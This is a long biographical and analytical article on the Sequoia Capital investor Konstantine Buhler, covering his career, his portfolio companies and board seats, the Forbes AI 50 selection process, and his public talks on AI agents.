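# Konstantine Buhler: his career, his investments at Sequoia Capital and his public work on AI agents

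## How did Konstantine Buhler get from Stanford to Sequoia Capital?

Konstantine Buhler is an investor at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm in the San Francisco Bay Area. He invests mainly in companies that make AI and business software, and he speaks publicly about AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over several steps. The usual account is that he earned three degrees at Stanford University, spent about three years at Meritech Capital, another venture capital firm, and joined Sequoia in December 2019. This outline is plausible, but much of the detail comes from websites that generate biographies automatically, probably from text he wrote himself.

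A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young private companies, called its portfolio companies. The firm profits when a larger company buys one of them or when the shares start trading on a stock exchange, and it passes most of the gain to the outside investors. Many of the companies fail, so a fund's result usually depends on a few large successes.

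Companies raise this money in rounds. A seed round pays for a first product, often before there are any customers. Early-stage rounds, usually called Series A and Series B, pay for a team and the first real sales. Growth-stage rounds come later and pay to expand a business that already works. In each round, a lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the most. The lead often also takes a board seat, which is a directorship with a vote and legal duties to the company. Owning shares does not by itself make an investor a director, and some investors get only a non-voting observer seat.

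Inside the firm, associates, vice presidents and principals look for companies and analyse them, and partners decide which ones to back. The meaning of "partner" varies between firms. At Benchmark, another venture capital firm, a newcomer in 2018 became one of seven partners with equal authority, responsibility and ownership, according to the blog Above the Crowd (2018). Other firms give the title to senior investors who have a much smaller share of the profits and little say in running the firm, and reserve "general partner" for the people in charge.

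### Stanford, Oxford and "AI engineer by training"

The Org's *Konstantine Buhler*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts, has the fullest list of Buhler's studies: a bachelor's degree in management science and engineering, a master's in computer science with a concentration in AI, and an MBA, all from Stanford. YesPress' *Konstantine Buhler*, an automated profile without references, lists the same three degrees in the same order. Neither profile dates the degrees or cites a Stanford source. Buhler writes on his Sequoia Capital team page, *Konstantine Buhler*, that he studied AI in college and graduate school, which is consistent with the list, but he doesn't name the university there.

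The profiles also credit him with academic distinctions, all of them unconfirmed. YesPress lists a Terman Engineering Award, a departmental award and the title of Arjay Miller Scholar, which it says means the top 10% at Stanford's business school. A second page on The Org adds a perfect 4.0 grade average.

Buhler also studied Byzantine art history at Magdalen College, Oxford, but accounts of this differ. The fuller profile on The Org describes the Oxford study as part of a Stanford overseas programme, while the site's second page calls it a "degree in Byzantine Art History". YesPress lists a minor in Byzantine art history and, separately, art theory at Oxford. The overseas programme version is preferable because it is the most specific and the most modest. It gives no reason to think that Oxford awarded him a degree.

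The Network Search's *Konstantine Buhler*, a profile laid out like a LinkedIn page, includes a first-person line describing him as an "AI engineer by training". Read literally, the phrase refers to his education, and a master's in computer science with an AI concentration would justify it. YesPress calls him an "AI engineer turned investor", which suggests an earlier engineering career that nobody has documented. Its own timeline goes directly from Stanford to Meritech. The Network Search lists no engineering job either, but it also omits Meritech, so its list is weak evidence that he never had one. He may have had an internship or a short job that no profile records, but on present evidence he trained in AI and then went into investing.

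### Meritech Capital and the move to Sequoia

Meritech is a growth-stage firm. *Max Motschwiller leaves Kleiner Perkins for Meritech* (Primack, 2015) calls it "later-stage" and reports that Motschwiller would be its sixth general partner, so the partnership was small about eighteen months before Buhler is supposed to have arrived.

According to YesPress, Buhler joined Meritech as an "MBA associate" in September 2016, became a vice president in May 2017 and a principal in December 2018, and left for Sequoia a year later. Firms normally hire MBA associates out of business school, so he may have finished his MBA around 2016, but this is a guess based on the job title. If YesPress's dates are right, he rose from the bottom of the investing staff to the rank just below partner in a little over two years.

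These steps remain uncorroborated. YesPress cites no source for them, and the profiles on The Org and The Network Search omit the Meritech years. Meritech's team page did not list Buhler in May 2026, but it shows current staff, so he would not appear there if he left in 2019. He probably did work at Meritech, since an automated site is unlikely to generate three false job titles with months attached, but the exact months are less reliable.

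The date of the move to Sequoia has somewhat better support. A third page on The Org also lists him at Sequoia "since December 2019". The two sites could easily have copied the same LinkedIn entry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Sequoia's page lists 22 companies under Buhler's name, each with the year the firm first invested. Twenty of those years are 2020 or later, which is roughly consistent with his arrival at the very end of 2019. The exceptions are the security-camera company Verkada (2019) and the life insurer Ethos (2017). If the reported date is right, Sequoia invested in Ethos before Buhler joined, so the listed years don't necessarily show when he began working with each company.

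Buhler's first post at Sequoia was partner for seed and Series A investments, according to YesPress. The move changed his work as well as his employer, because a seed investor often has only the founders and a plan to go on, while a growth investor can study years of sales figures before deciding. Buhler's team page fits seed investing. Among the things he looks for, he lists integrity, honesty and directness first, then determination and persistence, and only then the companies' data and algorithms.

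### How investments turn into jobs

Looking Buhler up gives the false impression that he has been a partner at about ten companies, several of them at once. This mistake affects many investors and has a simple cause.

Investors often list their portfolio companies in the work experience section of a LinkedIn-style profile, which has fields for job title, company and date. On The Network Search, Buhler's entry for Verkada reads "Partner @ Series B, C, D, E and Beyond", with the year 2019. People in venture capital understand this to mean that he is a partner at a firm that took part in those funding rounds, but a program that collects profiles would record a job title and an employer.

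The Org seems to have listed some of Buhler's investments as jobs. According to one page, he "started in 2016 as a Partner at Ethos Life", where he supposedly helped to provide life insurance, and later "joined Verkada as a Partner". The same page files him under the trading firm Citadel Securities. Another puts him on the organisation chart of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, with no direct reports and no team. He was an angel investor there, meaning he invested his own money. The OpenSea page also misspells the security company XBOW as "XBO".

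The profiles' dates also differ from Sequoia's. The Org lists his role at Citadel Securities as starting in January 2021, but Sequoia's page dates its first investment in the company to 2022. For Ethos, the profiles give 2016 and Sequoia gives 2017. According to YesPress's timeline, Buhler was a new associate at Meritech in the last months of 2016. He could have invested some of his own money in Ethos or helped its founders informally, and his team page lists "helping friends start companies" among his pastimes. But no profile explains the 2016 date, and it isn't evidence that he ever worked at an insurance company.

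Other errors don't have such an innocent explanation. VCBeast's *Konstantine Buhler*, another automated profile, names Vanta and MongoDB as his notable investments, but neither company is on his Sequoia page. MongoDB was already trading on the Nasdaq by July 2018, when Above the Crowd gave its ticker symbol and credited an earlier investment in it to Benchmark's new partner, so Buhler could not have backed it as a start-up from Sequoia.

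The automated profiles are useful mostly as leads on his career. They are most reliable for plain facts that he presumably typed in himself, such as the names of his degrees, and least reliable where software has rewritten those facts as a story.

### Why he became an investor

Buhler explains his choice of career with two stories. The first, on his team page, is about his high school hero, the inventor Nikola Tesla, who died alone and without money. Buhler thinks one great business partner would have made the difference, and he wants to be that partner "for the next Tesla". The second is about his grandfathers, who both built small businesses. In an interview for Ledgy's *My equity journey, with Sequoia Capital's Konstantine Buhler* (2022), he said he cares about equity, meaning shares in a company, because ownership had been at the core of any success his family had found.

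He gave both accounts for an audience of founders. Ledgy also makes software for managing equity, and Sequoia had agreed to lead its Series A round a few months before he first spoke there. The stories may well be sincere, but they don't cover how he got the job at Meritech or why Sequoia hired him, and he has left no comparable account of either.

### His position after Sequoia's reorganisation

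Sequoia has changed its leaders and much of its structure since Buhler joined. On 4 November 2025 Roelof Botha stepped aside after nearly a decade as "steward", the firm's name for its head. Garfinkle (2025), in *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia’s steward*, reported that two colleagues, Alfred Lin and Pat Grady, would take over the role. Newcomer, Dotan and Renbarger (2025), in *Sequoia's Unexpected Steward Shakeup*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Botha left the post because he was asked to, after some partners had raised concerns about his leadership style.

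Exactly a year later, Sequoia published a memo on what it had done since. Dina (2026), in *'We simply don't see the need'*, reports that the firm had merged its early-stage and growth teams, dropped its Monday partner meeting, shut its Arc accelerator (a programme for very young companies) and its Scouts programme, and decided to close its London office. It had also raised about $10 billion in new funds. In the memo, Sequoia blamed twenty years of expansion for a hierarchy that "crept over into the investing team", and announced changes to flatten the partnership. *Sequoia Capital restructures global operations, raises USD 10 billion in new funds* (webindia123, 2026) summarises the aim as letting founders draw on the whole team, whichever partner led the investment in their company.

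Lin and Grady halved the number of general partners, according to Colliander (2026) in *Sequoia halverar antalet partners*, an article in the Swedish outlet Realtid that draws on the Financial Times. Seven general partners signed the memo, so there were presumably about fourteen before.

People close to the firm disagreed about what the overhaul meant. Several told the Financial Times that it amounted to admitting mistakes, above all failing to take full advantage of the AI boom. Under Botha, Sequoia had warned of an AI bubble in 2024 and stayed out of two OpenAI funding rounds that year. Under Lin and Grady, it invested heavily in OpenAI's latest round and put more than $2 billion into its rival Anthropic. One source objected that the firm was erasing its own heritage rather than Botha's, and would become hard to tell apart from its competitors. The change of direction looks favourable for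 an AI specialist like Buhler, although none of these reports mentions him.

Dina and Colliander say there are seven general partners but don't name them, so it is unclear whether Buhler is one. Sequoia has more than seven partners in total. The London office alone had four, and Sourcery's *Sequoia Launches 2 New Early Stage Funds* named thirteen people on the early-stage team, including Buhler, when Botha was still part of it. Partners can also keep the title when their job changes substantially. Butcher (2026) reported in *Sequoia shuts London office in shock European retreat* that Luciana Lixandru, who turned down a move to San Francisco, said she would remain a partner and keep her board seats while investing her own money in European founders.

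Buhler's team page was still online on 20 November 2026, more than two weeks after the memo, so there is no sign that he was among those who left. The page lists him under "Investors" without giving a rank, and he uses the word "partner" there only to describe his relationship with founders. It still listed him under "Seed/Early" on 19 June 2026. The label had changed by 30 August, two months before the firm announced the merger of its teams, so the change isn't evidence that he was promoted or demoted with the memo. The profiles agree on the title "Partner at Sequoia Capital", and the evidence doesn't support a more exact one.

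## What does Buhler invest in, and on which boards has he sat?

Buhler's Sequoia page lists 22 companies. Almost all of those that the firm first backed from 2023 onwards build AI or sell products that depend on it. Public documents don't firmly establish that he has been a director of any of the 22. He was probably a director of Kumo, which made software for business predictions. He wasn't a director of Ethos, which sells life insurance online, when it prepared to go public in January 2026.

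### The virtuous data cycle

The main thing Buhler looks for in a business is what he calls the "virtuous data cycle". On his Sequoia Capital page, he says he wants businesses that gather customers and data, then use algorithms to serve those customers better. Better service should attract more customers, who bring more data. If this works, a company with an early lead becomes hard to catch, and an investor who buys shares at the seed stage gets that advantage at a low price.

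Ethos, for example, sells life insurance, which requires estimating how likely an applicant is to die while the policy is in force. It makes this estimate with predictive models and data from outside suppliers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ethos shares slide 11% after life insurance platform debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). In Buhler's scheme, every application leaves a record of the applicant's answers, the outside data and the model's decision. Ethos can use these records to adjust its models so that they handle more applicants without a human reviewer. Fewer people then give up halfway, so Ethos sells more policies and collects more records.

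About 95% of Ethos's applicants get a near-instant decision, according to *Ethos Technologies Inc Initiation*, a note from William Blair, an investment bank that helped to sell Ethos's shares. This doesn't show that customer data made the product fast, because Ethos could have started with good outside data and good models.

The cycle can also break. A competitor can buy the same outside data. It may take decades to find out whether a life insurance estimate was right, and Ethos leaves the risk to partner insurers, who presumably see the death claims first. In its share-offering filing, Ethos notes that state privacy laws can require it to offer customers an opt-in or opt-out before it shares their personal information with unaffiliated companies. The insurers can typically end their contracts with Ethos.

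Business customers may not want a supplier to learn from their data. Rox, which makes AI software for sales teams and is also on Buhler's list, promises never to train general models on customer data. It can still use a customer's records to serve that customer, but not to train models that serve others. That weakens the part of the cycle that would keep competitors out.

Kumo's own product is another reason to doubt the theory. Goldman (2026) reported in *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* that Kumo's model can predict which customers will leave, or which borrowers will default, without additional training. A competitor with an equally good general model could win customers without having served any before. Customer data still has some value, since further training improves the model's results by 10% to 30%, according to the news aggregator gentic.news. But if each customer's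 data mostly improves that customer's own predictions, a long customer list is less of an advantage than the theory suggests.

### The companies on his page

The table sorts the companies listed on Buhler's page as of 20 November 2026. The years show when Sequoia first invested. "Enduring" is Sequoia's label for companies that have gone public or been acquired.

| Field | Companies | What they do |
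|---|---|---|
| Business software | CaptivateIQ (2020), Dust (2023), Listen Labs (2023), Enter (2024), Rox (2024), Probook (2025) | Sales commissions, AI for office teams, customer interviews, legal disputes, sales, home repairs |
| Security | Verkada (2019), XBOW (2024), Ent (2025) | Cameras, software testing, protection of work by people and AI |
| Chips and computing | Sail Research (2025), Unconventional AI (2025), NUVACORE (2026) | AI infrastructure, efficient AI hardware, processor cores |
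| Drug discovery | Xaira (2024), Isomorphic Labs (2026) | Drug design with AI |
| Driverless cars | Waymo (2026) | Robotaxis |
| Finance | Citadel Securities (2022), EDX Markets (2022) | Securities trading, a digital asset exchange |
| Consumer | Draftea (2021), Odessia (2025) | Real-money gaming, travel booking |
| "Enduring" | Ethos (2017), Kumo (2021), Quilt (2023) | Life insurance, business predictions, sales support |

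Sequoia first invested in half of these companies at the seed stage, which fits Buhler's reported job. Four were already at the growth stage: Verkada, Citadel Securities, Waymo and Isomorphic Labs.

The page listed 15 companies on 19 June 2026. Sequoia has since added Ent, Isomorphic Labs, Listen Labs, Odessia, Probook, Sail Research and Unconventional AI, and has removed none. Of the seven, only Isomorphic Labs has 2026 as its first year, so most of the additions were older investments that the page had left out. They may have been missing because start-ups often keep early funding quiet, or because Buhler took over some of the companies from colleagues.

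Buhler's portfolio shifted toward AI in 2023, judging by the year of first investment. The earlier companies worked on security cameras, sales commissions, gaming and life insurance, along with two financial firms and Kumo, the only one whose main product was AI. The fifteen companies from 2023 onwards include several that sell AI agents, such as XBOW, whose system attacks software to find its weaknesses, and Listen Labs, whose system interviews customers. Others supply computing power for AI or apply it to medicine and driving. Much of the venture industry turned to AI in these years, so the shift isn't strong evidence of unusual foresight.

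### What the page leaves out

Buhler's page doesn't give investment amounts or identify the partner who led each deal. Several companies are linked to more than one Sequoia partner. CaptivateIQ and Kumo, for instance, also appear on Sequoia Capital's *Carl Eschenbach*, the page of a colleague with a background in selling business software. Eschenbach's page lists both companies as starting at seed, while Buhler's lists them as starting at the early stage.

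The page can also be out of date. In June 2026, it still listed Quilt as a current company, nine months after Rox bought it.

The date for Verkada also needs care, since Buhler reportedly joined Sequoia only in December 2019. Kando, an undated business database, lists Sequoia and Meritech as co-leaders of Verkada's $40 million Series B, at a pre-money valuation of $500 million. If that is right, Buhler could have known Verkada from Meritech and continued working with it at Sequoia. This is a guess, but it would explain why a seed investor has a growth-stage camera company on his list. Verkada (2025) has since announced a valuation of $5.8 billion and more than 30,000 customers.

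### Kumo

Buhler's role in Kumo is better documented than his role in any other investment. In Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Kumo*, he writes that he met Jure Leskovec, one of Kumo's founders, while taking Leskovec's Stanford course on mining large datasets as an AI graduate student.

Leskovec and Vanja Josifovski, who had worked together at Pinterest, contacted Sequoia in late 2020 with some ideas but no settled plan. They discussed about a dozen possibilities with the firm over six months. Buhler says they and Sequoia then searched together for a third founder and found Hema Raghavan, who led AI work on growth at LinkedIn. If his account is accurate, Sequoia helped shape the company before it had a product.

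Kumo's founders chose to make predictions from business databases, which keep customers, orders and products in separate but linked tables. Engineers can spend months turning these tables into something an ordinary AI model can use. Kumo treats every record as a point in a network and every link between tables as a connection, and its model learns directly from the network.

Sequoia led both funding rounds that Kumo announced in 2022, an $18.5 million Series A in April and an $18 million Series B in September. Kumo quoted Buhler as a partner at Sequoia when it announced the Series A. Craig Sherman and Rob Ward, two senior people at Meritech, are among Kumo's advisers and individual investors, which fits the account that Buhler used to work at Meritech.

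Nvidia, the AI chip company, bought Kumo in 2026. According to Goldman, the three founders moved to Nvidia in May, and the terms remained private. gentic.news cites a report in The Information that put the price above $400 million, more than ten times what Kumo had raised. These figures don't show Sequoia's return, which depends on how much of the company it owned. Nvidia continued with the technology, and in September *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular Sets a New Accuracy-Efficiency Frontier for Tabular Prediction* (Qu, 2026) presented a new model under the Kumo name.

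### XBOW, Enter, Rox and Quilt

XBOW automates penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's software with permission to find its weaknesses. Its AI looks for a flaw, works out the cause, runs tests to show how an attacker could exploit it and suggests a repair. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with XBOW* reports that XBOW solved 75% of a set of web security benchmarks without human help. Its founder, Oege de Moor, is a former Oxford professor who sold an earlier company to GitHub and then created GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot.

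Sequoia led XBOW's seed round and gave de Moor a place in its Arc programme. The announcement doesn't give the amount or credit a particular partner. Buhler's page lists 2024 as the year of the first investment, and The Network Search gives his role as "Partner at Seed and Beyond", so he was probably involved from the start. XBOW is still on his list of current companies.

Less is public about his part in three other AI companies: Dust, Rox and the Brazilian legal company Enter. Sequoia first invested in Dust in 2023 and in the other two in 2024, all at the seed stage. His page now lists Dust and Rox as "early" stage and Enter still as seed, though these labels may be out of date. It doesn't include the sums invested.

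Quilt made AI assistants that fill in the long questionnaires large buyers send to possible suppliers. FinSMEs (2024) reported a $2.5 million seed round led by Sequoia. Rox announced on 23 September 2025 that it had bought Quilt. According to Rox, Quilt's chief executive, Daniel Chen, was a former Sequoia partner. Chen joined Rox, and within a month the Quilt team had added its form-filling feature to Rox's product.

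Rox did not give a price in its announcement. Sequoia had invested in both companies, which are both on Buhler's list, so it may just have exchanged its Quilt shares for Rox shares. The sale is therefore weak evidence that Quilt was a financial success.

### Citadel Securities and Ethos

In January 2022, Sequoia led a $1.15 billion investment with the crypto investor Paradigm for a minority stake in Citadel Securities, according to Markets Media's *Citadel Securities Sells Stake to Sequoia and Paradigm* (2022). Citadel Securities was already one of the world's large trading firms. Alfred Lin, who now jointly heads Sequoia, took the board seat and spoke for Sequoia in the announcement, which doesn't mention Buhler. Buhler may have worked on the deal or with the company afterwards, but there is no sign that he led it.

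Ethos, which has had the most public outcome of any company on his list, began trading on the Nasdaq on 29 January 2026. Cooley's *Ethos Announces $200 Million IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold about 5.1 million shares at $19 each and existing shareholders sold about 5.4 million. So slightly more than half of the $200 million went to existing shareholders.

The offering valued Ethos at about $1.2 billion (Reuters, 2026), less than half the $2.7 billion that PYMNTS's *InsurTech Ethos Technologies Files for IPO* gives for July 2021. The shares fell 11% to $16.85 on their first day and were at $10.89 when William Blair began covering the company. By June they had risen above the offer price, according to *Ethos Technologies IPO*, a page from the broker Capital.com. Sequoia first invested in 2017, presumably at a much lower price, so it may well have made money. But it made that decision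 before Buhler's reported arrival, so he can't be credited with it.

### His board seats

The Org lists Buhler as a "Partner" at CaptivateIQ, EDX Markets, Ethos and Kumo, and YesPress also connects him with all four. The title may reflect only an investment, so it doesn't establish that he sat on their boards.

The evidence is clearest for Ethos, whose filing lists nine directors as of 4 January 2026. Buhler isn't one of them. Roelof Botha, then a Sequoia partner, had been on the board since October 2018, and Sequoia Capital's *Ethos Technologies* lists only Botha as its partner on the company. Buhler was probably never a director, since Sequoia already had one there when he joined Sequoia. He could have attended board meetings as a non-voting observer, which a list of directors wouldn't show.

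Kumo is the most likely of the four to have had Buhler on its board. It lists Buhler, Eschenbach and a third investor, Bill Coughran, directly after its executives and separately from its advisers and individual investors, as companies often do with their boards. The list identifies Eschenbach as chief executive of the software company Workday, so it isn't just a list of Sequoia contacts. Sequoia Capital's *Hema Raghavan*, a page about one of the founders, names Buhler and Eschenbach as the firm's partners on Kumo. But neither the company's list nor the funding announcement that quotes Buhler calls the three men directors. If Buhler had a seat, it presumably ended with the sale to Nvidia.

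Buhler may have sat on CaptivateIQ's board. Fenwick, the law firm that represented the company, says that Sequoia led its $13 million Series A, so Sequoia may well have taken a board seat. Sequoia also led the $100 million Series C with ICONIQ Growth and Accel. But Eschenbach, who has long experience of selling software to large companies, is at least as plausible a choice as Buhler. CaptivateIQ (2025) announced that it had appointed Dennis Lyandres, a software sales executive, to its board, but this doesn't show who represented Sequoia.

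It is also unclear whether Buhler has sat on the board of EDX Markets. Sequoia was a founding investor in the exchange and led its Series B jointly with the crypto investor Pantera in January 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Pantera. The Japanese group SBI Holdings led a later $76 million round, according to Fenwick. A founding investor would normally want a director, and Buhler is the obvious candidate if he handled the investment, but Sequoia Capital's *EDX Markets* names no partner. The Org includes him on EDX's organisation chart, but it also put him on OpenSea's, where he had only invested his own money.

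### Investments that others credit to him

VCBeast wrongly credits Buhler with Vanta and MongoDB. Botha has been on MongoDB's board since December 2013, according to Ethos's filing, so software may have credited Buhler with a company connected with his firm. Something similar may have happened with Vanta, which makes software for compliance checks.

*The Speech That Redefined AI's Economic Future* (2025), an online article about Buhler, adds Datadog, a cloud monitoring company that isn't on his Sequoia page. He could have worked on Datadog as a junior investor at Meritech, or Datadog could be an error for DataRobot, an AI company that The Org connects with him. DataRobot isn't on his Sequoia page either and may be another personal investment, like OpenSea.

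## How did Buhler come to speak publicly about AI agents?

Buhler came to the subject through the AI 50, Forbes's annual list of promising private AI companies. He has worked on the list since 2019, which gives him a reason to comment each year on where the industry is going. Sequoia's 2024 essay on the list was mainly about productivity and presented agents as the next step. In 2025 Buhler made agents the main subject of both his essay on the list and his talk at AI Ascent, Sequoia's invitation-only conference for AI founders and researchers.

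### The first list

Forbes published the first AI 50 in September 2019 with one data partner, Meritech, and described Buhler as a principal there. This is better evidence of his time at Meritech than the automated profiles are, because Forbes gave his title while he held the job. More than 350 companies applied. Meritech received their submissions, according to Solutions Review's *Examining Top Data Analytics Firms in the 2019 Forbes AI 50*.

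Buhler also told Forbes readers how he judged start-ups. He separated companies that sell tools for building AI from companies that use AI to solve one industry's problem. He asked whether AI made the product faster, cheaper or more accurate than the alternatives, and whether the company had private data that would keep improving it. The data test is an early version of the "virtuous data cycle" he now looks for at Sequoia. He didn't mention agents, and he thought a general system that could learn anything a human can was a long way off.

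Buhler disclosed at the time that Meritech owned shares in Verkada and DataRobot, and that he had personally invested in Viz.ai, which makes stroke-detection software. All three companies were on the list. The disclosure suggests that he knew DataRobot through Meritech, which would explain why The Org connects him with it.

By the third list, in 2021, Buhler had moved to Sequoia, which had joined Meritech as a partner on the list. He probably brought the project with him, although Forbes doesn't explain why Sequoia joined. That year, *Covid-19 Devastated Some Industries But Accelerated AI Use By Companies* quoted him on "AI workbench" companies, which build platforms that other businesses can adapt.

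*Most of America's Most Promising AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used the list's 2019 edition to study founders' origins. Any bias in the selection would carry over into research like this.

### How Forbes chooses the companies

For the 2026 list, Forbes published a call for entries and contacted thousands of start-ups. To be eligible, a company had to be private and more than 50% independent, according to Forbes's *AI 50 2026* (2026). Applying was free, and applicants described their business model, technical staff and use of AI. They also gave figures for valuation, revenue and fundraising, and some of the figures were given in confidence. Forbes, Meritech and Sequoia also looked for strong companies that hadn't applied, using Forbes's own reporting and public sources such as PitchBook, Crunchbase and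 LinkedIn.

An algorithm that Buhler developed then did the first screening, according to Forbes (2026). It combines the companies' own data with outside signals, such as employee satisfaction scores, funding history and customer traction, to assess qualities such as financial strength and organisational culture. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much each signal counts. Forbes tells applicants that withholding data won't harm them but that full details can improve their visibility in the screening, so a company with good figures probably gains by sending them.

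A panel of judges assessed the top 70 companies on technical rigour, technical potential and competitiveness. Forbes's editors then chose the final 50 and published them alphabetically, without ranks.

The screening probably matters more than the judging. Forbes received some 1,860 submissions in 2025, according to *Forbes Releases Seventh Annual 2025 Ai 50 List Highlighting 142 45* (2025), apparently a copy of a Forbes press release. If about as many companies applied in 2026, the screening removed roughly 96% of them, and the judges and editors removed only 20 more companies. Forbes calls the algorithm an initial review, while Sequoia's *AI 50*, a short description of the project, presents it as the means of selecting the companies, which fits these numbers better.

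Forbes doesn't give a date for Buhler's algorithm. Popkin and colleagues reported that the data partners were already using an algorithm in 2021, which cut nearly 400 qualified entries to 100 and also prioritized diversity. It may have been an earlier version of Buhler's.

### Sequoia's companies on the list

Two investors therefore help select a list that can include their own companies. A place on it can help a start-up attract customers, staff and further investment, all of which raise the value of its investors' shares.

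Besides his role in the algorithm, Buhler was one of the sixteen judges for the Forbes AI 50 in 2026, twelve of whom worked at venture capital firms. In 2021, only one of the eight judges Forbes named came from a venture firm, and most were academics and company researchers. Mayfield, another investor, announced in *Partering with Forbes on the AI 50 & Brink List* (2026) that it was the sponsoring partner for the 2026 list.

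To limit conflicts of interest, Forbes bars judges from evaluating companies in which they have a financial stake, leaves the final choice to its editors, and publishes the judges' relevant holdings. It disclosed seventeen for Sequoia, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Harvey and Notion.

Sixteen of the seventeen are among the 50 companies named in Metodo Viral's *Forbes AI 50 2026* (2026), a write-up on a marketing site. The exception is Decart, which may have been a finalist that the judges or editors turned down. The disclosure also leaves out two listed companies that Sequoia has backed: fal, which provides infrastructure for generating images and video, and Sierra, which makes customer service agents. Sequoia's *Partnering with fal* announced that the firm was leading fal's Series D. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026) names Sequoia among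 the investors in a round announced 18 days after the list came out. Including these two, Sequoia has invested in at least 18 of the 50 companies, or 36%.

This share doesn't show favouritism, though it looks suspicious. Lightspeed, a venture firm with a judge on the panel but no reported part in the algorithm, disclosed sixteen holdings, all of them on the list. Large AI companies raise money from many investors, so any big firm that invests heavily in AI will own shares in a lot of them. Buhler's own portfolio hardly benefits, since only one of the 22 companies on his Sequoia page, Listen Labs, made the 2026 list. Sequoia credits the article announcing that investment to two of his colleagues.

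The screening is the weak point, because Forbes describes a recusal rule for judges but none for the person who designs the algorithm or for the partners when they suggest companies that haven't applied. An algorithm that uses funding history may also favour companies with rich investors, even if nobody intends it to. Forbes could test for this by publishing how many Sequoia and Meritech companies entered and how many reached the last 70. Because no judge comes from Meritech, the disclosures don't cover Meritech's holdings.

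Another concern is confidentiality, because revenue figures from hundreds of private companies would be valuable to any investor. Forbes doesn't say how much of this data its partners can see. In a video interview for Forbes (2024), Buhler said he was "pretty sure" that almost all of that year's companies had strong revenue, and that the list's editor, Kenrick Cai, would know because he had seen the final numbers. This suggests that Buhler hadn't seen all of them himself.

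His first example of a strong company in that interview was Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. Cai pointed out that Sequoia was an investor, and Buhler confirmed it. Forbes had also chosen Notion for the magazine feature that accompanied the list.

### From productivity to agents

Buhler told Cai that the 2019 list looked "radically different" from the 2024 one. Computer vision and self-driving vehicles were very popular in 2019. By 2024, most attention had shifted to generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request.

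Sequoia's *AI 50* (2024), the firm's essay on that year's list, is about the "broadening scope of AI". Buhler may have written it, since the essay and a talk he gave that March share the theme of future companies. It cites changes in the list as evidence. The number of general productivity companies serving businesses had doubled from four to eight, as companies that started with one use added others. Writer, for example, had expanded from marketing to every corporate department. The number of consumer and semi-professional creative software companies had also doubled, from three to six.

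The second half of the essay discusses agents, mostly in predictions. Sequoia expected AI systems to work together in networks, which would need new infrastructure for computing and communication. It thought agents could also found and build companies. The firm expected future companies to be smaller and far more numerous, and thought a single AI engineer might run a large one.

Buhler told Cai that he already used Dust, one of Sequoia's portfolio companies, to put the same question to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. He compared their answers and then asked one model to build on another's. He decided how to coordinate the models himself, and an agent would take over some of those decisions.

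A year later, agents had become the main subject. In Sequoia's *AI 50* (2025), Buhler wrote that earlier assistants gave people information but left them to act on it, while the new products could complete whole workflows. His main example was Harvey, whose software reviews, drafts and revises documents and helps with negotiations and case management. He also cited Sierra for customer service and Cursor, which can write entire software features from a description in plain English. He acknowledged that accuracy and security were still problems.

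The essay's boldest claim is that the listed companies "proved that AI can be trusted with meaningful workloads". A place on the AI 50 can't establish this, because selection is based on a company's finances, culture, technology and market position, and Forbes doesn't describe any test of whether a product finishes its tasks reliably. Harvey is also among the holdings Sequoia disclosed in 2026. Buhler declared his interests when he wrote about the first list, but not in the 2025 essay.

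He also expected that in 2026 consumers would get AI products that handle whole tasks, such as booking travel or managing a schedule. The 2026 list offers little support for this, because the companies that Metodo Viral describes as making agents (Sierra, Decagon, EliseAI and Cognition) sell mainly to businesses or software developers. But a list of start-ups wouldn't show what large technology companies were offering consumers.

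### AI Ascent and *Training Data*

Buhler has been on stage at AI Ascent since it began. He hosted the first one, in March 2023, with his colleagues Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, according to *Sequoia Capital’s Mighty Struggle* (2023). Around 100 people attended, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Within weeks, Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023) released a recording of him on stage at another AI event with founders of Anthropic and Kumo, a company in his portfolio. They discussed why it was an exciting time to work in AI.

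The three partners hosted again on 20 March 2024, according to a transcript of Sequoia's *The AI opportunity* (2024). In the opening talk, Grady described the size of the market, Huang covered the state of generative AI, and Buhler discussed the longer term. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2024* (2024) gives his subject as how AI would "infuse the companies of the future".

The partners kept this division in later years. On 2 May 2025 Buhler spoke about the "agent economy" and the technology it would require, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025). He uses the term for a system in which agents exchange resources and make transactions. This talk probably did the most to connect his name with agents. Just over 100 people attended in person, but the full keynote, which Sequoia put on YouTube five days later as *AI's Trillion-Dollar Opportunity* (2025), has had about 451,000 views. The keynote had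 three speakers, so the views don't measure interest in Buhler alone.

By 20 April 2026, Buhler had moved on to a broader subject, arguing that a "cognitive revolution" would follow the same course as the Industrial Revolution but be bigger and faster. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) records Sonya Huang, rather than Buhler, declaring 2026 the year of agents.

Buhler wasn't the first at Sequoia to concentrate on agents. The firm's podcast, *Training Data*, opened in June 2024 with an episode about them, and Huang and Grady wrote an essay to accompany it. The descriptions of the first 18 episodes on Sequoia's podcast page don't mention Buhler. He later co-hosted an episode with Huang, and in June 2026 he was the only credited host for an interview with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. His interest in agents was part of a wider effort at the firm, though "agent economy" is his own term.

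### The Bloomberg interview

Buhler discussed agents with a financial audience on 7 October 2025, when Francine Lacqua interviewed him for Bloomberg at a conference held by Citadel Securities. Buhler lists Citadel Securities among his investments, but the episode summary of Bloomberg's *Sequoia Partner Konstantine Buhler Talks Agentic AI* does not include this connection. He and Lacqua also discussed a large deal between OpenAI and the chip company AMD, and his conversation with Jensen Huang.

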